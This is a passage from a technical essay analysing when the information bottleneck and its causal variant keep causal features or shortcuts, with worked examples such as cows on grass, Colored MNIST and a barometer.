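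But redundancy doesn't make a feature unstable. On human data, the gene sets that the algorithm found reached the best available predictive performance in five of six validation data sets, each from a different laboratory or measuring platform than the discovery data. A gene that is correlated with a disease but doesn't cause it may stay correlated everywhere. S is a shortcut because its relation to the label changes, and we can't tell whether a feature's relation to the label will change from the existence of a second Markov boundary.

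One response is to trust only the variables that appear in every Markov boundary. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, published in 2026, treats these variables as the most plausible causes and leaves the others as candidates for experiments. The others need to remain candidates because, in the example with three genes, the only gene in both boundaries is an effect of the disease, and the gene that causes the disease is in just one. When the two boundaries are {C} and {S}, they have no variable in common.

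Knowing the order of events is not enough to identify the causal graph either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Judea Pearl under which the time order and the probabilities together identify the graph without full faithfulness. One of its conditions is that every combination of values has a positive probability. If no cow ever stands on sand, this condition fails. The graphs Y ← C → S and C → S → Y then fit the data equally well, even if we know that the animal came first, the background second and the label last.

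The problem is at least detectable from the data. A faithful graph can have no arrow between Y and C if they are independent given S, and none between Y and S if they are independent given C. If both hold, Y is connected to neither feature. But Y is correlated with both, so no graph on these three variables is faithful. A careful researcher could conclude that each feature screens off the other, but not which one is the cause.

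### Screening in information and screening for accuracy

A shortcut can make the causal feature useless for guessing the label without screening it off. Let C be a fair coin toss, let Y equal C except for random flips in 25% of cases, and let S equal Y except for random flips in 10%. This is the 90% environment of Colored MNIST with single bits in place of images. Taken separately, the features carry

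I(Y;C) = 1 − h(0.25) = 0.19 bits

I(Y;S) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

To find out what C adds to S, we can separate the cases where the two agree from those where they disagree. They agree in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases, and Y then equals S with probability 0.675/0.7 = 0.964. They disagree in the remaining 30%, where Y equals S with probability 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. So

H(Y|C,S) = 0.7 × h(0.964) + 0.3 × h(0.75) = 0.40 bits

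I(Y;C|S) = 0.47 − 0.40 = 0.07 bits.

C still carries information about the label because it changes how confident the guess should be, so a bottleneck objective that puts enough weight on the label favors keeping some of that information. But C never changes the best guess. S is right with probability 0.964 when the features agree and 0.75 when they disagree, so guessing S is best in both cases. Guessing from both features is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as guessing from S alone.

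S screens C off for accuracy when adding C to S does not make the best guess right more often. For two binary features, S only needs a lower error rate than C, provided that the two labels are equally common, the pattern of errors is the same for both labels, and each feature is right more than half the time. C can then improve the guess only where the features disagree, and exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. The features make the same errors when they agree, so the one with fewer errors overall is right more often when they disagree. This holds even if the errors of C and S are correlated.

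The table varies the error rate of S and keeps the 25% error rate of C.

| Error rate of S | I(Y;S) | I(Y;C\|S) | Accuracy from S | Accuracy from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 0.008 bits | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.07 bits | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.12 bits | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 0.16 bits | 70% | 75% |

In this example, the shortcut S screens off the causal feature C in terms of information only if S matches the label perfectly, but it screens off C in terms of accuracy as long as S errs less often than C.

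A lower error rate may not be enough for a shortcut to screen off the causal feature when the errors depend on the label. Suppose that half the pictures show cows, half of the cows have visible horns, and no camel has any. A rule that answers "cow" only when it finds horns is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose also that the background is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the horns. Horns on a sandy background still prove that the animal is a cow, so using both features raises accuracy from 90% to 92.5%.

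When one label is more common, the causal feature can still improve accuracy even if the shortcut is more reliable. Suppose that 80% of the pictures show cows and the rest show camels, and that the shape is wrong 25% of the time and the background 10%, with errors independent of each other and of the label. When the shape indicates a cow and the background a camel, the animal is a cow with probability 0.06/0.105 = 0.57. The best guess is then a cow, so using both features raises accuracy from 90% with the background alone to 91.5%.

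The number of bits that C adds also doesn't determine whether C improves the guess. Suppose that, in the model with independent label noise, a quarter of the labels are flipped and the background matches the noise-free label 90% of the time. Given the background, C again adds 0.07 bits, but this time it raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, because the background can help predict the label only by helping to predict C.

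*Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) draws a similar distinction between feature sets that are equivalent in information and those that are equivalent in performance. In one of its examples, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when a feature is present and 0.6 when it is absent, and the feature is present half the time. The best guess is 1 in both cases, so knowing the feature does not raise accuracy above 75%, but the feature still carries 0.09 bits of information about the label. A causal feature can therefore be useless for accuracy even when there is no shortcut.

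Researchers usually train classifiers on log loss but report accuracy. In the binary example, adding C can lower log loss by 0.07 bits but does not change accuracy. So if accuracy stays the same when the causal feature is removed from the input, that does not show that the shortcut screens it off. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos recommend fitting a model to both sets of features and testing whether it predicts better than a model fitted to either set alone. They warn that this test needs much more data than a comparison of performance, and that with small samples it will wrongly classify features as equivalent.

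### When the shortcut reverses

Now suppose S differs from Y in 90% of test cases, while C still matches Y in 75%. A predictor that follows S falls from 90% accuracy to 10%, and one that follows C stays at 75%. The predictor that uses both features and is most accurate in training also falls to 10%, because it always predicts the value of S.

Using C does lower the predictor's log loss on the reversed data. Its loss is 2.45 bits per case, compared with 3.00 for the best training predictor that uses S alone and 0.81 for the one that uses C alone. Guessing with even odds would give a loss of 1 bit. The information from C makes the predictor less confident in some of its wrong answers but corrects none of them.

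As with the cows on the coast, the reversal leaves the information values unchanged. S still carries 0.53 bits about the label and C still adds 0.07, so we could not detect the reversal by calculating these quantities separately in each environment.

Mixing reversed examples into the training data would help only if their share, λ, were large enough. S is wrong in 0.1 + 0.8λ of all cases, which exceeds C's 25% error rate when λ is above 0.1875. Above that threshold, the best guess follows C. When C determines the label, any share above zero is enough given unlimited data, since C is always right when the two disagree.

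### Screening, representations and use

The statement that a shortcut "screens off" the causal feature can easily turn into a statement about a trained model. Three claims need to be kept apart:

| Claim | Condition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| S screens C off from the label | I(Y;C\|S) = 0 | The training distribution |
| The representation holds nothing about C beyond S | I(Z;C\|S) = 0 | What the model computes from the input |
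| The model does not use C | Changing C with S fixed leaves the output unchanged | How the model responds to an intervention |

Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the shortcut screens the causal feature off from the reward. They combine this with an assumption about learning cost to reach a conclusion about the representation.

Screening alone does not show that the representation lacks C. If S is an exact copy of a noisy label, C adds no information about the label, but a Z that copies the whole input still contains all the information about C. Conversely, if Z consists of S alone in the binary example, it contains no information about C beyond what S provides, although C would have added 0.07 bits about the label.

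A model can also hold C without using it. Its representation may record both features while its final step gives C a weight of zero. Recovering the shape from Z would show that the information was present, but not that it affected the output.

A model can rely entirely on C even when I(Z;C|S) is zero on the training data. If the background always matches the animal, the shape can be inferred with certainty from the background, so no representation can add information about it. I(Z;C|S) is then zero for every Z, including one that records only the shape. This quantity can distinguish between models only on data in which shape and background sometimes disagree.

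The claim that a model does not use C can be about its answers or its probabilities. In the binary example, changing C from agreeing with S to disagreeing with it lowers the best predictor's probability for the value of S from 0.964 to 0.75, but never changes its answer. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would conclude that the predictor ignored C, but recording the probabilities would reveal that it did not.

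When the causal feature C and the shortcut S screen each other off, screening cannot explain why a network would rely on S, because redundancy is an equally good reason to discard either feature. For example, a classifier that uses only the shape (C) and one that uses only the background (S) can give identical outputs on every training picture.

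## Which features does the information bottleneck keep?

The information bottleneck minimises I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), so it penalises every bit that a representation Z keeps about the input X. If two classifiers give the same answers on every training image, this penalty might still favour one. Whether it favours the causal feature C or the shortcut S depends on how each relates to the label Y in the training data.

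### Grouping inputs by their label probabilities

A representation Z is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input X has about the label Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal sufficient if it also has the smallest I(X;Z) of any sufficient representation. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that Salmon's classes are a minimal sufficient representation. Two inputs x and x′ belong to the same class exactly when P(Y|X = x) = P(Y|X = x′), and Z records only the class.

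To see why, take two inputs that occur with probabilities w₁ and w₂ and have label 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If Z no longer distinguishes them, label 1 has their weighted average probability, p̄, in the merged group. With h(p) again the entropy of an event with probability p, the information lost about the label is

(w₁ + w₂) h(p̄) − w₁ h(p₁) − w₂ h(p₂).

This is zero when p₁ = p₂ and positive otherwise. Merging inputs with equal label probabilities therefore saves bits without losing information about the label, while any further merging loses some of that information.

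In the cow and camel model, the animal and background match in 90% of pictures, but the label depends only on the animal. The four combinations of animal and background therefore form two groups, cows and camels. Recording both features would take 1.47 bits, while recording only the group takes 1 bit. The minimal sufficient representation keeps the animal's shape and drops the background. The remedy of Ahuja and colleagues relies on this case.

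The binary example of the previous section, where C matches the label 75% of the time and S matches it 90% of the time, is different:

| C | S | Share of cases | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 0.04 |

The label probability differs across all four feature combinations, so merging any two would lose information about the label. The minimal sufficient representation therefore keeps both features in full, including the shortcut.

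A lower β allows some loss. Tishby and colleagues show that the best assignment of inputs to groups satisfies

P(z|x) ∝ P(z) · 2^(−β D(x,z)),

where D(x,z) is the divergence between P(Y|x) and P(Y|z). It measures the extra log loss, in bits, from predicting the label of x with the label probabilities of group z. The input enters this formula only through P(Y|x), so two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same assignment at every β. It makes no difference whether the evidence for the label came from the shape or the background.

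As β falls, a given divergence matters less, and inputs with similar label probabilities are merged. In the binary example, the closest pairs of label probabilities are 0.96 with 0.75 and 0.04 with 0.25. The inputs in each pair share a value of S but differ in C. Merging each pair leaves two groups, one for each value of S, with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Keeping C instead would require merging 0.96 with 0.25 and 0.75 with 0.04.

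### Four encoders for the binary example

An encoder is the rule that produces Z from X. The table compares four deterministic encoders, which record neither feature, only C, only S, or both. The last three columns give the bottleneck objective at three values of β, where lower is better.

| Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
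| C | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.81 | 0.06 | −2.77 |
| S | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 | −1.66 | −9.62 |
| Both | 1.88 bits | 0.60 bits | 1.28 | −1.12 | −10.14 |

Recording S is better than recording nothing when β is above 1/0.531, or about 1.9. Adding C to S provides another 0.07 bits about the label and takes only 0.88 more bits, because S already gives some information about C. Recording both is therefore better than recording S alone only when β is above 0.881/0.070, or about 12.6.

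Recording C alone is never best. It takes as many bits as recording S alone and provides less information about the label, so recording S is better at every positive β. As β decreases from a large value, the representation loses the causal feature first and the shortcut second, so compressing harder cannot remove the shortcut while keeping the causal feature.

This ordering does not depend on which feature is causal. If S were wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, C would be the better single feature. In the cow and camel model, where the shape determines the label, recording the shape is the best of the four options at every β above 1.

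### Encoders that use chance

The bottleneck also allows random encoders, which can do better than all four. In the binary example both labels are possible for every input, so every divergence in the formula of Tishby and colleagues is finite. Each input therefore has some chance of landing in every group the encoder uses, so a deterministic encoder with two or more groups can't be optimal here at any finite β.

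At β = 2, recording S exactly gives an objective of −0.06. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from S, gives an encoder that copies S with probability 0.96 when C agrees with S and 0.86 when C disagrees. It keeps 0.665 bits about the input and 0.403 about the label, for an objective of −0.14. Noise reduces the information kept about the input, and the encoder adds more noise when the label is less certain. The representation therefore contains a trace of C, but only as evidence of how reliable S is. At β = 5 the trace almost vanishes, because the same procedure gives an encoder that departs from S in about one case in 800.

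Random encoders also shift the thresholds. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that keeping nothing can remain optimal even when β is well above 1. It relates the β at which this changes to the maximum correlation between input and label, which is the largest correlation that any function of one can have with any function of the other. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) extends the idea to later transitions, using the inverse square of a maximum correlation that accounts for the information already in Z.

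In the binary example, the inverse square is about 1.47 before Z records anything, so a very noisy encoder is better than none well before recording S in full becomes worthwhile at 1.9. Once Z records S, the inverse square is about 9.3. Above that value, adding a faint trace of C lowers the objective, although recording C in full isn't worthwhile until 12.6. Label noise raises these thresholds. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) illustrates such a transition with handwritten 0s and 1s and 20% label noise. If the noise flips a fifth of the labels and the digits are perfectly legible, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.8.

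All of this changes the exact numbers, but the objective still rewards keeping the information that best predicts the label in training, so it does not produce an encoder that keeps C and discards S.

### When the two features always match

Suppose that C and S correspond one to one in the training data, as when every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. For any encoder that uses C, we can build one that uses S by replacing each value of C with the value of S that always accompanies it. The two encoders produce the same Z for every input from the training distribution, so they have the same I(X;Z), the same I(Z;Y), and the same objective at every β.

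In the cow and camel model, both encoders have an objective of 1 − β. They differ only on pictures that never occur in training, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Each of these could go into either group, so four deterministic encoders fit the training data equally well:

| Encoder | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the shape | Cow group | Camel group |
| Uses the background | Camel group | Cow group |
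| Cow group if either feature suggests a cow | Cow group | Cow group |
| Cow group only if both do | Camel group | Camel group |

The objective weights each input by its probability in training. These two kinds of picture have probability zero, so the encoder can treat them in any way, even assigning them at random, without changing the objective's value. The bottleneck therefore does not determine how the encoder treats inputs that never occur in training. That must depend on something the objective omits, such as how hard each feature is to learn.

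The argument also holds for measures of compression other than I(X;Z). *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists several variants of the objective, including the deterministic bottleneck and the conditional entropy bottleneck, which replaces I(X;Z) with I(X;Z|Y). All these quantities depend only on the joint distribution of X, Y and Z. That distribution is the same whether the encoder uses C or S, so each variant gives the two encoders the same score.

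Exceptions in the training data break the tie. With one mismatch in 1,000 pictures, the shape gives 0.011 bits more information about the label than the background does. Both still take 1 bit to record, so the shape's objective is lower by 0.011β. At β = 10 the difference is 0.11 bits, and an exact optimiser given the true distribution would select the shape. But a training set that happens to contain no exceptions gives an exact tie again.

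Pooling data from several environments doesn't help either, because the bottleneck treats the pool as a single joint distribution. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) accordingly lists compression as a generic constraint on representations, separate from causal constraints such as invariance across environments.

An objective meant to remove a particular kind of spurious information has to refer to that information. For example, in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) penalise the information that a recommended item's representation contains about an observed confounder, which in their case is the user. The designer has to know what the confounder is and have data on it.

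### Nuisances and shortcuts

A theorem about minimal sufficient representations can look like a guarantee against spurious reliance. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance N as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(Y;N) = 0. Examples are an object's position in the picture or its orientation. They prove that if Z is sufficient and depends on N only through the input, then

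I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right side is the number of bits Z contains beyond its information about the label. Reducing I(X;Z) while keeping Z sufficient therefore lowers the limit on how much information Z can contain about nuisances. When the input determines the label, the right side is zero for a minimal sufficient representation, which must then be independent of every nuisance. When the label is noisy, Achille and Soatto's equivalence holds up to a residual of at most H(Y|X).

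The definition of a nuisance excludes shortcuts, because a shortcut predicts the label in training. A short derivation of the bound shows where this matters:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y).

The first inequality holds because Z depends on Y and N only through X. The last requires Y and N to be independent. If N predicts Y, Z may add little information about Y once N is known, so I(Z;Y|N) can be smaller than I(Z;Y) and the bound can fail.

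The background in the cow and camel model is not a nuisance. With p = 0.9, the shape is the minimal sufficient representation Z, and I(X;Z) and I(X;Y) are both 1 bit. If the background were a nuisance, Z would have to be independent of it. But the shape carries 0.531 bits about the background because cows usually stand on grass, so Z is correlated with the background even though it uses only the shape.

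The nuisance in this model is W, which is 1 when the background doesn't match the animal. W is independent of whether the animal is a cow. Achille and Soatto prove that one can always write the input as a function of the label and some nuisance, and here the label and W determine both features. The theorem correctly implies that the shape contains no information about W. But when every background matches, W is always 0, so requiring Z to be independent of W doesn't restrict Z.

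In the binary example, the nuisances are the errors of C and S. The minimal sufficient representation keeps both features, and therefore keeps 0.88 bits of information about these errors. Achille and Soatto would still call it maximally insensitive to nuisances, because the term requires only that no other sufficient representation contain less information about them.

Achille and Soatto say that invariance to nuisances should keep a classifier from overfitting to spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training data. This makes sense for a correlation that arises by chance in a small sample, if Z is minimal and sufficient for the true distribution. But a bottleneck computed from the sample uses only the sample's distribution. In that distribution the correlated variable carries information about the label, so it doesn't meet the definition of a nuisance.

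Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, adds a category that comes closer to shortcuts. A redundant factor R is independent of the label once another factor F is known. Then

I(R,F;Y) = I(F;Y) and I(R,F;X) ≥ I(F;X),

so dropping R loses no information about the label and may save bits. Kudo's example is the background behind a cow or camel when people label the animal by its shape. This is the fully informative case, where the argument works as long as animal and background sometimes disagree. If they always match, each is redundant given the other, and the same two formulas justify dropping the shape. In the binary example S isn't redundant at all, since it adds 0.41 bits about the label to what C provides.

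### The variational bottleneck

Mutual information is hard to compute for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) mentions discrete variables and jointly Gaussian variables as cases where it is easier to compute. The paper makes the information bottleneck usable with neural networks by replacing each term of the objective with a bound that can be estimated from examples.

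Their encoder is a network that takes an input x and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution P(z|x). The system draws Z from this distribution and passes it to a second network, the decoder, which outputs label probabilities q(y|z). In the notation used here, training minimises the average over the training examples of

−log q(y|z) + (1/β) D[P(z|x) ‖ r(z)],

where D is again the divergence between two distributions, and r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, in their experiments a standard Gaussian. (Alemi and colleagues write β where this formula has 1/β, so their large β means strong compression.)

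The first term is the log loss. No decoder can have an average log loss below H(Y|Z), so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The second term measures how far the distribution of Z for a given input is from the reference distribution. If every input produced the reference distribution, Z would contain no information about the input. The term's average over inputs is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

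Neither term identifies the causal feature. Suppose that the encoder represents one value of a binary feature by a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and the other value by one with mean −m and the same variance. The compression term, before weighting, is then

½(m² + v − 1 − ln v)

in natural-log units, whether the feature is C or S. If the two match in every training example, the log loss is the same too. In the binary example the log loss is lower for S, so the variational method favours the shortcut for the same reason as the exact one.

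On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the test error from 1.38% for an ordinary network to 1.13% at β = 1,000. Their best results came when the compression term was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, whereas a digit's label takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The term is an upper bound, so the true I(X;Z) may have been smaller, but these figures give no reason to think that the best-performing representation was close to minimal. It may have had room for much besides the label. Errors rose sharply once β fell below about 100, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to Z having too few bits to distinguish ten classes.

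### When the input determines the label

The gradual merging in the binary example depends on noisy labels. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, study what happens when each input has only one possible label. I(Z;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Z) nor H(Y), so for any β above 1

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y).

A representation that copies the label reaches this minimum, so it is optimal for every finite β above 1. For β below 1, the best representation carries no information. Changing β therefore doesn't produce a range of more and less detailed summaries. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that nearly deterministic labels cause nearly the same problem.

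One proposal is to square the compression term. With the ordinary objective, each extra bit about the input increases the penalty by the same amount and, until Z contains the whole label, provides one bit about the label, so either all of these bits are worth keeping or none are. With the squared term, each extra bit increases the penalty by more than the one before, so different penalty weights lead to different amounts of compression.

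But the right amount of compression doesn't guarantee a meaningful representation. Let Z equal the label with probability α and a fixed blank symbol otherwise. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives every level of compression between an empty summary and a full copy of the label, and Z always has as much information about the label as that level allows. Yet Z is compressed by erasing the label at random, not by grouping similar inputs. An optimal summary of dog and kitchenware photographs therefore need not merge collies with retrievers before it merges collies with teapots.

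Kolchinsky and colleagues tested these points on handwritten digits, using a network with a hidden layer of two noisy units. The ordinary objective gave only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one with all the digits in a single cluster. The digits collapsed into one cluster at a β of about 2.2 instead of the theoretical 1, a difference they attributed to practical details of the optimisation. The squared objective produced intermediate numbers of clusters, as predicted. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third. Other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently.

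Their third caveat is that if a network classifies every training example correctly, each layer must contain all the information about the label. Later layers may keep less information about the input than earlier ones, but not less about the label. This does not establish whether trained networks do compress.

Most training sets are deterministic in this sense because each picture appears once, with one label. This includes Colored MNIST, even though some of its labels are flipped. If the bottleneck is applied literally to such a set, a copy of the recorded labels, including the flipped ones, is an optimal solution. An encoder that could recognise each picture individually could produce this copy from memory. The thresholds of 1.9 and 12.6 apply when the encoder has access only to the values of C and S, or when the distribution is that of the whole population. The objective leaves out what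 a network can compute and how it is trained, both of which limit the solutions it reaches in practice.

Kudo's analysis of label smoothing gives a practical example of the noisy copy. Label smoothing is a common training method that lowers the recorded label's target slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over all the labels. Kudo treats a label drawn from the network's output probabilities as Z, and proves that smoothing gives optimal bottleneck solutions at any chosen level of compression if the network is flexible enough and no input has two labels.

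When two labels are equally common and the target for the recorded one is 90%, Z is the recorded label with a 10% chance of error. Z contains 0.531 bits about the input and 0.531 bits about the label, which is the most label information that this amount of compression allows. Kudo also reports experiments in which smoothing made networks less sensitive to nuisances and redundant factors. If two features always match, optimality alone can't explain why a network uses one rather than the other. A network that gives 90% to "cow" whenever it detects the animal's shape would be optimal on the training pictures, and so would one that does this whenever it detects grass.

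## Can the bottleneck keep only causal information?

A barometer predicts storms but does not cause them. Suppose that air pressure is low half the time and that low pressure usually brings a storm. The barometer and the weather each match the pressure in 90% of cases, with independent errors. The reading and the weather then agree in 82% of cases, so the reading carries 0.32 bits of information about the weather. If the reading is the input X and the weather is the label Y, the ordinary information bottleneck records the reading once β is large enough, even though moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

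This is no problem for a forecaster, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what to change. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, therefore replace the term for label information, I(Z;Y), and minimise

I(X;Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z)), where I_c(Y | do(Z)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(Z)).

H_c(Y | do(Z)) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets Z, so the causal information gain, I_c, measures how much control Z gives over Y. Setting the barometer leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather, so the gain is zero and the best representation at every β is empty.

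Unlike mutual information, the causal gain can be negative. Suppose a household turns the heating on exactly when it is cold outside, so the room is always comfortable and there is no uncertainty about comfort. If someone set the heating without regard to the weather, and half the days were cold, the room would be comfortable only half the time. Uncertainty about comfort would rise from 0 to 1 bit, so the gain is −1 bit.

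### Interventions on a representation

A representation is only a summary of the input, so nobody can set it directly. To set Z to z, we have to choose an input that the encoder summarises as z, and there may be several. Simoes and colleagues choose among them at random, with probabilities

p*(x|z) = q(z|x) p*(x) / Σ_x′ q(z|x′) p*(x′).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder, and p*(x) is a prior over interventions, which states how often we would choose each input if we had no particular z in mind. Simoes and colleagues make all inputs equally likely. The effect of setting Z is then the average effect of the chosen inputs:

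p(y | do(Z = z)) = Σ_x p*(x|z) p(y | do(X = x)).

For example, if X gives the positions of two switches and Z counts how many are on, do(Z = 1) means turning on exactly one switch, with each equally likely to be chosen.

Simoes and colleagues are free to specify how setting Z changes the input because Z is an artificial summary. This definition would be doubtful for a quantity that already exists in the world. For example, they note that how raising a room's temperature affects its air particles may depend on the radiator.

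### Backdoor adjustment

The formula still contains p(y | do(X = x)), which requires either an experiment or a way to calculate the result of one from ordinary data. Simoes and colleagues use backdoor adjustment, a standard method of causal inference. It needs a set of recorded variables V that contains nothing downstream of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. In the barometer example, air pressure is such a variable. The effect of setting the representation is then

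p(y | do(Z = z)) = Σ_v p(v) Σ_x p(y|x,v) p*(x|z).

The last factor gives the inputs the intervention selects. The middle factor, p(y|x,v), is the distribution of the label among cases with input x and background conditions v. Among cases with the same v, the common cause is fixed, so the remaining association between X and Y is causal. The first factor, p(v), weights each value of v by its share of the whole population.

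This calculation uses p(v), whereas ordinary prediction would use p(v|x), the shares among cases where x occurred naturally. When the barometer reads low, the pressure is low 90% of the time, so the probability of a storm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When someone sets the barometer to low, the pressure is still low only half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If nobody had recorded the pressure, this adjustment would be impossible. The association between barometer readings and storms would then fit equally well with a graph in which barometers cause storms. In this form, the causal bottleneck can handle a common cause only if that cause is measured.

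### Experiments with known causes

With very large β, the ordinary bottleneck separates inputs with different label probabilities, P(Y | X = x). The causal version separates inputs with different effects, P(Y | do(X = x)). Simoes and colleagues prove this for when compression has no weight and Z has exactly as many values as there are different effects.

They tested the method on three small artificial systems. The algorithm received the joint distribution and an adjustment set but not the equations. In the simplest system, the label depended on whether a number was odd or even, and there was no common cause. The causal and ordinary bottlenecks are the same in this case, and every run recovered the odd–even distinction.

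In the next system, two binary inputs affected the outcome only through their sum, so the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) had the same effect. A common cause also influenced both the first input and the outcome. The pair (0,1) occurred only when this cause took its lower value, so the two pairs predicted different outcomes. The causal bottleneck grouped them correctly in 98% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck grouped (0,1) with (0,0) instead, which Simoes and colleagues attribute to confounding.

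Their published equations do not quite support this explanation. Under them, grouping (0,1) with (1,0) loses 0.09 bits of information about the outcome, while the grouping that the ordinary bottleneck produced loses 0.17. An exact optimiser limited to three groups would have chosen the causal grouping simply because it preserves more information about the outcome, so the failure may have come from the search procedure.

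The mouse-gene experiment is better evidence. Let M₁ to M₄ be 1 when a mouse has a mutation at each of four positions in a gene, and let L be 1 for laboratory strains and 0 for wild-derived ones. Body mass, in arbitrary units, is

L + M₁ + M₂ + (2 − M₃) M₁M₂ + noise.

Mutations 1 and 2 each have a small effect alone and a large one together. Mutation 3 reduces their joint effect but otherwise does nothing. Mutation 4 has no effect on weight. But mutations 3 and 4 each occur in 70% of wild-derived mice and 30% of laboratory mice, so mice with mutation 4 weigh on average 0.41 units less than mice without it.

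The gene can have four effects on body mass, so Simoes and colleagues allowed Z four values. With strain as the adjustment set, the causal bottleneck found the correct grouping in 95% of runs. This grouping ignores mutation 4 and separates mice with mutations 1 and 2 according to whether they also have mutation 3.

Instead of making that last distinction, the ordinary bottleneck used its fourth value to separate out mice that had mutations 3 and 4 but neither of the first two. Because 84% of these mice are wild-derived, separating them helps predict body mass through strain. This adds 0.058 bits of information about body mass, while accounting for the protective effect of mutation 3 adds 0.055, since only 9% of mice have both of the mutations it acts on. The ordinary bottleneck's objective therefore slightly favored the non-causal distinction.

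All these success rates come from runs that gave compression no weight and fixed the number of values of Z in advance at the correct one. Simoes and colleagues also tested intermediate settings, which have no known correct answer, and found that putting more weight on control never reduced control. The systems had at most four binary inputs, and the method as they present it works only for discrete variables.

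### The choice of interventions

Simoes and colleagues point out that their method requires only enough knowledge of the causal graph to justify the adjustment set, not the full graph. It also requires the prior p*(x), which matters a great deal when the input contains a shortcut. The table shows how much information each feature provides in the cow and camel model at p = 0.9 and in the binary version of Colored MNIST. The last two columns give the causal gain, first with all inputs equally likely and then with inputs weighted by their frequency in training.

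| Z records | I(Z;Y) | Gain, equal prior | Gain, training prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's shape | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Background | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Digit | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Colour | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.03 bits |

With the equal prior, setting Z to "grass" means choosing a grassy picture that is as likely to show a camel as a cow, so the background gives no control over the label. With the training prior, 90% of the chosen pictures show cows. The background then seems to give as much control over the label as information about it, even though the objective uses interventions throughout. The equal prior, which someone has to choose, is what breaks the link between animal and background.

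When animal and background always match in training, half of the interventions under the equal prior produce cows on sand or camels on grass, and the training data provide no label probabilities for these pictures. The causal objective would favour the shape if we knew how people label them. Without that knowledge, the causal objective, like the ordinary bottleneck, does not distinguish shape from background unless someone labels some edited pictures or assumes that the background has no effect.

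Colored MNIST also requires outside knowledge. Backdoor adjustment does not apply, because the label causes the colour and no adjustment set can block the path between them. The gains in the table instead follow from the graph, in which changing the colour does not change the label. Given that knowledge, the causal bottleneck with an equal prior keeps the digit and drops the colour, which the ordinary bottleneck never does in this example.

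Control over the label can also be the wrong goal. Suppose the input is an X-ray image and the label is the presence of a tumour. Editing the image does not change whether the patient has a tumour, so every part of the image has a causal gain of zero, and the causal bottleneck discards all of it, including the tumour's shadow. The causal bottleneck suits problems where the input causes the label, but it removes stable predictors along with shortcuts when the label causes the input.

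### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define a good representation without an information bottleneck. They call a feature non-spurious if adding it would be enough to produce the label. Write Y(Z = z) for the label that a picture would have had if its feature had been set to z. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency,

P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y).

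The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a picture that has neither it nor the label would add the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog would turn on the label "dog", but adding grass would not. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would remove the label. Like compression, it penalises redundant features. A representation that records "dog's face and four legs" scores poorly, because hiding a leg changes the feature but leaves a dog in the picture.

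Both probabilities concern what would have happened to an individual picture, so even a perfect experiment may not determine them. Wang and Jordan therefore use a lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient:

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)).

This bound can be well below the true probability of necessity and sufficiency. In the example by Kugler and colleagues where the effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, the bound and the causal information gain are both zero, but the true probability is 0.5.

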